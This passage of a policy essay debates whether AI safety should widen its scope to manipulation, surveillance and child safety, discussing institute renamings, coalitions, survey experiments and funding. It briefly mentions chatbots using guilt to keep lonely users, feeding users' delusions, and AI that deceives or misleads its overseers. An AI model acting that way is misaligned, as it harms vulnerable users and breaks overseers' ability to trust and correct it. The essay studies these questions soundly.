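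Albergotti agreed, and compared the field with the American agency that protects workers from injury. Nobody expects that agency to retrain people who have lost their jobs or cut carbon emissions. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied in the same article that safety had always had a broad meaning and that other people were trying to narrow it. She added that some of the broader topics, including young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers, had support from both parties.

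The word "safety" has lost favour with the US and British governments. In May 2025 the Trump administration planned to rename the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change in June, the new name was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that national security had been used as cover for "censorship and regulations", though FedScoop judged that the institute's main role would stay about the same. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name.

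It is less clear that the broad meaning was to blame. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that it was, and that many officials who are now put off by the word "safety" would listen to arguments about extinction if someone had the chance to explain them. But a government that wants companies to build AI quickly has reason to dislike "safety" whatever the word covers. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, interprets the renaming as a turn towards innovation and speed. Both causes may have contributed, and the public statements aren't enough to separate their effects.

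Misinformation researchers lost their grants, which is a more serious loss than the American institute's change of name. *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (Michigan Public, 2024) reported that Republicans had accused the Stanford Internet Observatory, a leading research team, of censorship, and that its future was in doubt by June 2024. This suggests that the political backlash depends on the topic. Misinformation researchers have to decide which claims are false, and the people who made those claims will object. Surveillance is less partisan, since the House of Representatives passed a bill against warrantless data purchases in 2024. Researchers can also study manipulation without judging political claims, for example by measuring whether a chatbot uses guilt to stop a lonely user from leaving.

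### Allies

Steinhardt's 2026 proposal is partly an argument about politics. He credits child-safety advocates with doing the most to block a proposed ten-year US ban on state AI laws. He expects them to support independent testing of AI systems too, because they already care about what chatbots do to children. On this view, work on manipulation would give AI safety a new constituency.

A wider scope could bring AI safety more public support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 report, describes a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. It argues that worries about jobs, children and mass surveillance could lead voters to care about the larger dangers. Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that people were feeling these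 worries now, and that this did not mean they disbelieved in more extreme risks.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would move people to act. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked which were the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

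This supports an alliance with child-safety groups, but it offers little support for widening the scope in other ways. None of the six themes was privacy or surveillance. Mental health did badly, mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, a harm close to the delusions that worry Steinhardt. The researchers compared messages with one another and did not observe whether anyone later signed a petition or called a politician. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, whose survey data the paper uses to argue for mobilising the public.

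Allies also have their own priorities. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a popular movement trying to address everyone's concerns might end up dropping extreme risk. Suppose a bill sets age limits for companion chatbots and requires outside tests for models that deceive their developers. If its sponsors have to cut one to win the last few votes, they will probably keep the age limits, which parents have demanded, and drop the tests. Leicht also fears that a badly run movement would damage experts' credibility with politicians.

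McCoy replied that Congress will pass something anyway, and that whoever takes part will shape it. Transformer adds that existential risk already ranks last among the public's AI concerns, so it may never get into a bill on its own. This is a fair answer to the claim that safety advocates should avoid coalitions, but Leicht's worry remains. Advocates could reduce the danger by asking for measures that serve both groups, such as a law giving independent evaluators access to a company's models and training records. Such a law would have no separate clause on extreme risk for anyone to cut.

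A coalition also doesn't need a shared definition. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough that different groups can work together on it while understanding it differently. Child-safety groups can support the same testing law as people who fear extinction without either group joining the other's field. So the prospect of allies is a good reason to do some work on manipulation, but a weaker reason to redefine AI safety.

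### Whether one worry crowds out another

People on both sides fear that their concerns will lose attention. For years, critics of the extinction debate said it distracted the public from harms AI was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

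The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people rate AI as less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment that rating rose by 0.18 points. The results were more mixed on how serious immediate harms would be. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such fall in the larger third experiment.

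So a few alarming headlines don't seem to make people stop caring about bias or job losses. People who want to keep AI safety narrow have the opposite fear, that talk of present harms will weaken concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested this by comparing concern about extinction in the group that read only about immediate harms with that in the control group, but their article reports no such test. They have published their data, so somebody else could run it. A commenter on *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* noticed the gap and warned against assuming that the result holds in both directions.

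Survey answers also can't show what happens to money or politicians' time, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has publicly dropped it for both institutions and individuals. He thinks the safety and ethics camps have helped each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, despite their reluctance to work together.

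Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) disagree in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated systems. They argue that research on existential risk can take so much funding that emotional manipulation gets neglected. They also object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by trillions of possible future people, because the result outweighs any violation of a living person's rights, whatever the evidence about either. The worked comparison above is open to the same objection, since its result depends heavily on the 1,000 units assigned to loss of control.

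People can worry about two things at once, but money spent on one can't be spent on the other, so funders' policies matter more for crowding out than how readers feel after seeing five headlines. Funders have already made different choices about scope. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest, runs a call for people to start new AI safety organisations and automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk, according to Manifund. The OpenAI Foundation includes AI's effects on young people in its programme.

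### Tests that could teach manipulation

Research on manipulation could also make manipulation easier. Steinhardt wants researchers to simulate how people respond to a chatbot, so that they can test many models cheaply, and to check the simulations against studies of real people. One commenter on the proposal objected that a good simulation of how AI affects people would also show how to use AI to influence them. Another thought the hardest task would be to design a test accurate enough to find dangerous effects but useless for training a model to produce them.

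Steinhardt took the objection seriously but thought the simulations would do little to help an unscrupulous company. They would cover only people's short-term reactions, and a company with millions of users can already experiment on them. Outside evaluators have no users to experiment on, so a simulation should help them more than it helps the companies. It would let them test a model and compare different companies' models under the same conditions.

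This argument is convincing for a company like Meta, which has already trained an assistant on its users' heart reactions. It is less convincing for a political campaign or a small intelligence agency, which, like an evaluator, has no chatbot users and would therefore gain from a simulation. This is a practical concern, because a similar tool, the reward model described earlier, made a small open model much more persuasive.

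Evaluators could keep the simulated users private and publish only the scores. That would reduce the danger, but it would also make it harder for companies to check whether a bad score was fair. For long-term effects, Steinhardt would rely on studies of real people, like the Facebook experiment described earlier. Such studies are much less useful to a manipulator because they measure the harm without supplying a tool for producing it. Tests of how well models identify anonymous people raise the same problem, and publishing their scores is likewise safer than publishing their methods.

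### What the safety label leaves out

Some critics who care a great deal about surveillance also oppose a wider scope, because they don't want AI safety to absorb the issue. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), Brian Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, responded to a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris extended the term to threats against individuals and communities. Chen thought the speech was clever politics but feared how the term would affect the debate.

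He drew on *The First Civil Right*, a book by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa about American policy after the Second World War. President Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and described this protection as a right to safety from "lawless violence". According to Murakawa, this wording made police violence look legitimate as long as officers followed the rules. Reformers then tried to improve procedures and make police forces more professional, and the stronger institutions they helped build later filled America's prisons.

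Chen expects something similar with AI. Once people treat surveillance as a safety problem, they will naturally audit it, and auditors check whether a camera network makes mistakes or leaks data. If the network passes, the police have a certificate for a system that residents may never have wanted. Wang asks a related question, "safety for whom?", and observes that automated systems often harm poor people and minorities while working as intended.

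The historical parallel is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that safety rules must lead only to procedures such as audits. Governments have banned asbestos and lead paint on safety grounds without first requiring manufacturers to audit them. The European Union's AI Act also bans some kinds of face recognition. Chen's warning applies more strongly to the existing AI safety field, because its members' expertise is mostly in testing and modifying models. If they led the work on police surveillance, they would probably produce better tests, and a legislature might wrongly assume that having a test settles whether the police should have the cameras.

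Loi and colleagues add an argument that people with a narrow view of AI safety might accept. They argue that human rights violations weaken democracy, and that weaker democracies fail to cooperate, which leaves the world unable to deal with existential threats. They think forecasters give such causal chains too little weight because they are harder to model than a misaligned AI, though they acknowledge that this needs more research. If they are right, lawyers who defend privacy are already reducing catastrophic risk, whether or not they call themselves safety researchers.

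### Three ways to organise the work

The field could respond in at least three ways. It could become one broad field that covers every harm from AI. It could stay separate from the people who work on privacy and civil rights but cooperate with them on shared problems. Or it could remain narrow and include a problem only when someone can describe how it might lead to catastrophe.

| | One broad field | Two cooperating fields | Narrow field that requires a path to catastrophe |
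|---|---|---|---|
| City-wide police cameras | In | Rights groups lead, and safety researchers measure what the AI can do | In only if the network could help to entrench a regime |
| Chatbot that feeds delusions | In | Either field could lead | In only if the work also bears on a larger danger, such as AI that misleads its overseers |
| Money | All topics compete for one budget | Each field has its own budget, and joint projects draw on both | Only topics with a path to catastrophe compete |
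| Likely failure | Fashion or politics decides what gets funded | Problems fall between the fields | The field ignores ordinary harms until they become very large |

One broad field makes the most sense for people who trust funders to compare very different harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related argument, calling for a joint approach to short-term and long-term risks to avoid inefficient specialisation. A broad field could limit dilution by setting aside a fixed share for the new topics. Ten per cent of the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 would be $185 million, about seven times what the EFF spends in a year.

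Funders may not stick to such limits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on existential risk, divided its main 2026 round into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. It expected the Freedom track to recommend $2 million to $4 million in grants, but the track recommended $31.2 million, more than twice as much as the Main track, according to Manifund. The extra money may have gone to excellent projects, but the episode could add to worries about dilution.

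The narrow arrangement protects existing priorities best, but it gives researchers an incentive to include a speculative path to catastrophe in every proposal. It would also exclude a study of delusions in ordinary users that might have shown, years early, how a more capable system would mislead an engineer.

Cooperation between two separate fields suits surveillance well, because the main remedies are laws and court orders, which privacy organisations already know how to get. They mainly need technical evidence, which safety researchers could supply. The arrangement also answers much of Chen's objection, because the people who test police cameras would not decide whether the police should have them. However, somebody would have to fund the joint work, and the two research communities have few connections now.

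Manipulation is harder to divide in this way. The harm often comes from how a company trains its model, which safety researchers already study. Psychiatrists and child-safety groups can describe what chatbots do to people, but someone still has to find out which training reward caused the behavior. No older profession has the access or the skills to do that, so the work might not get done if AI safety left it to another field.
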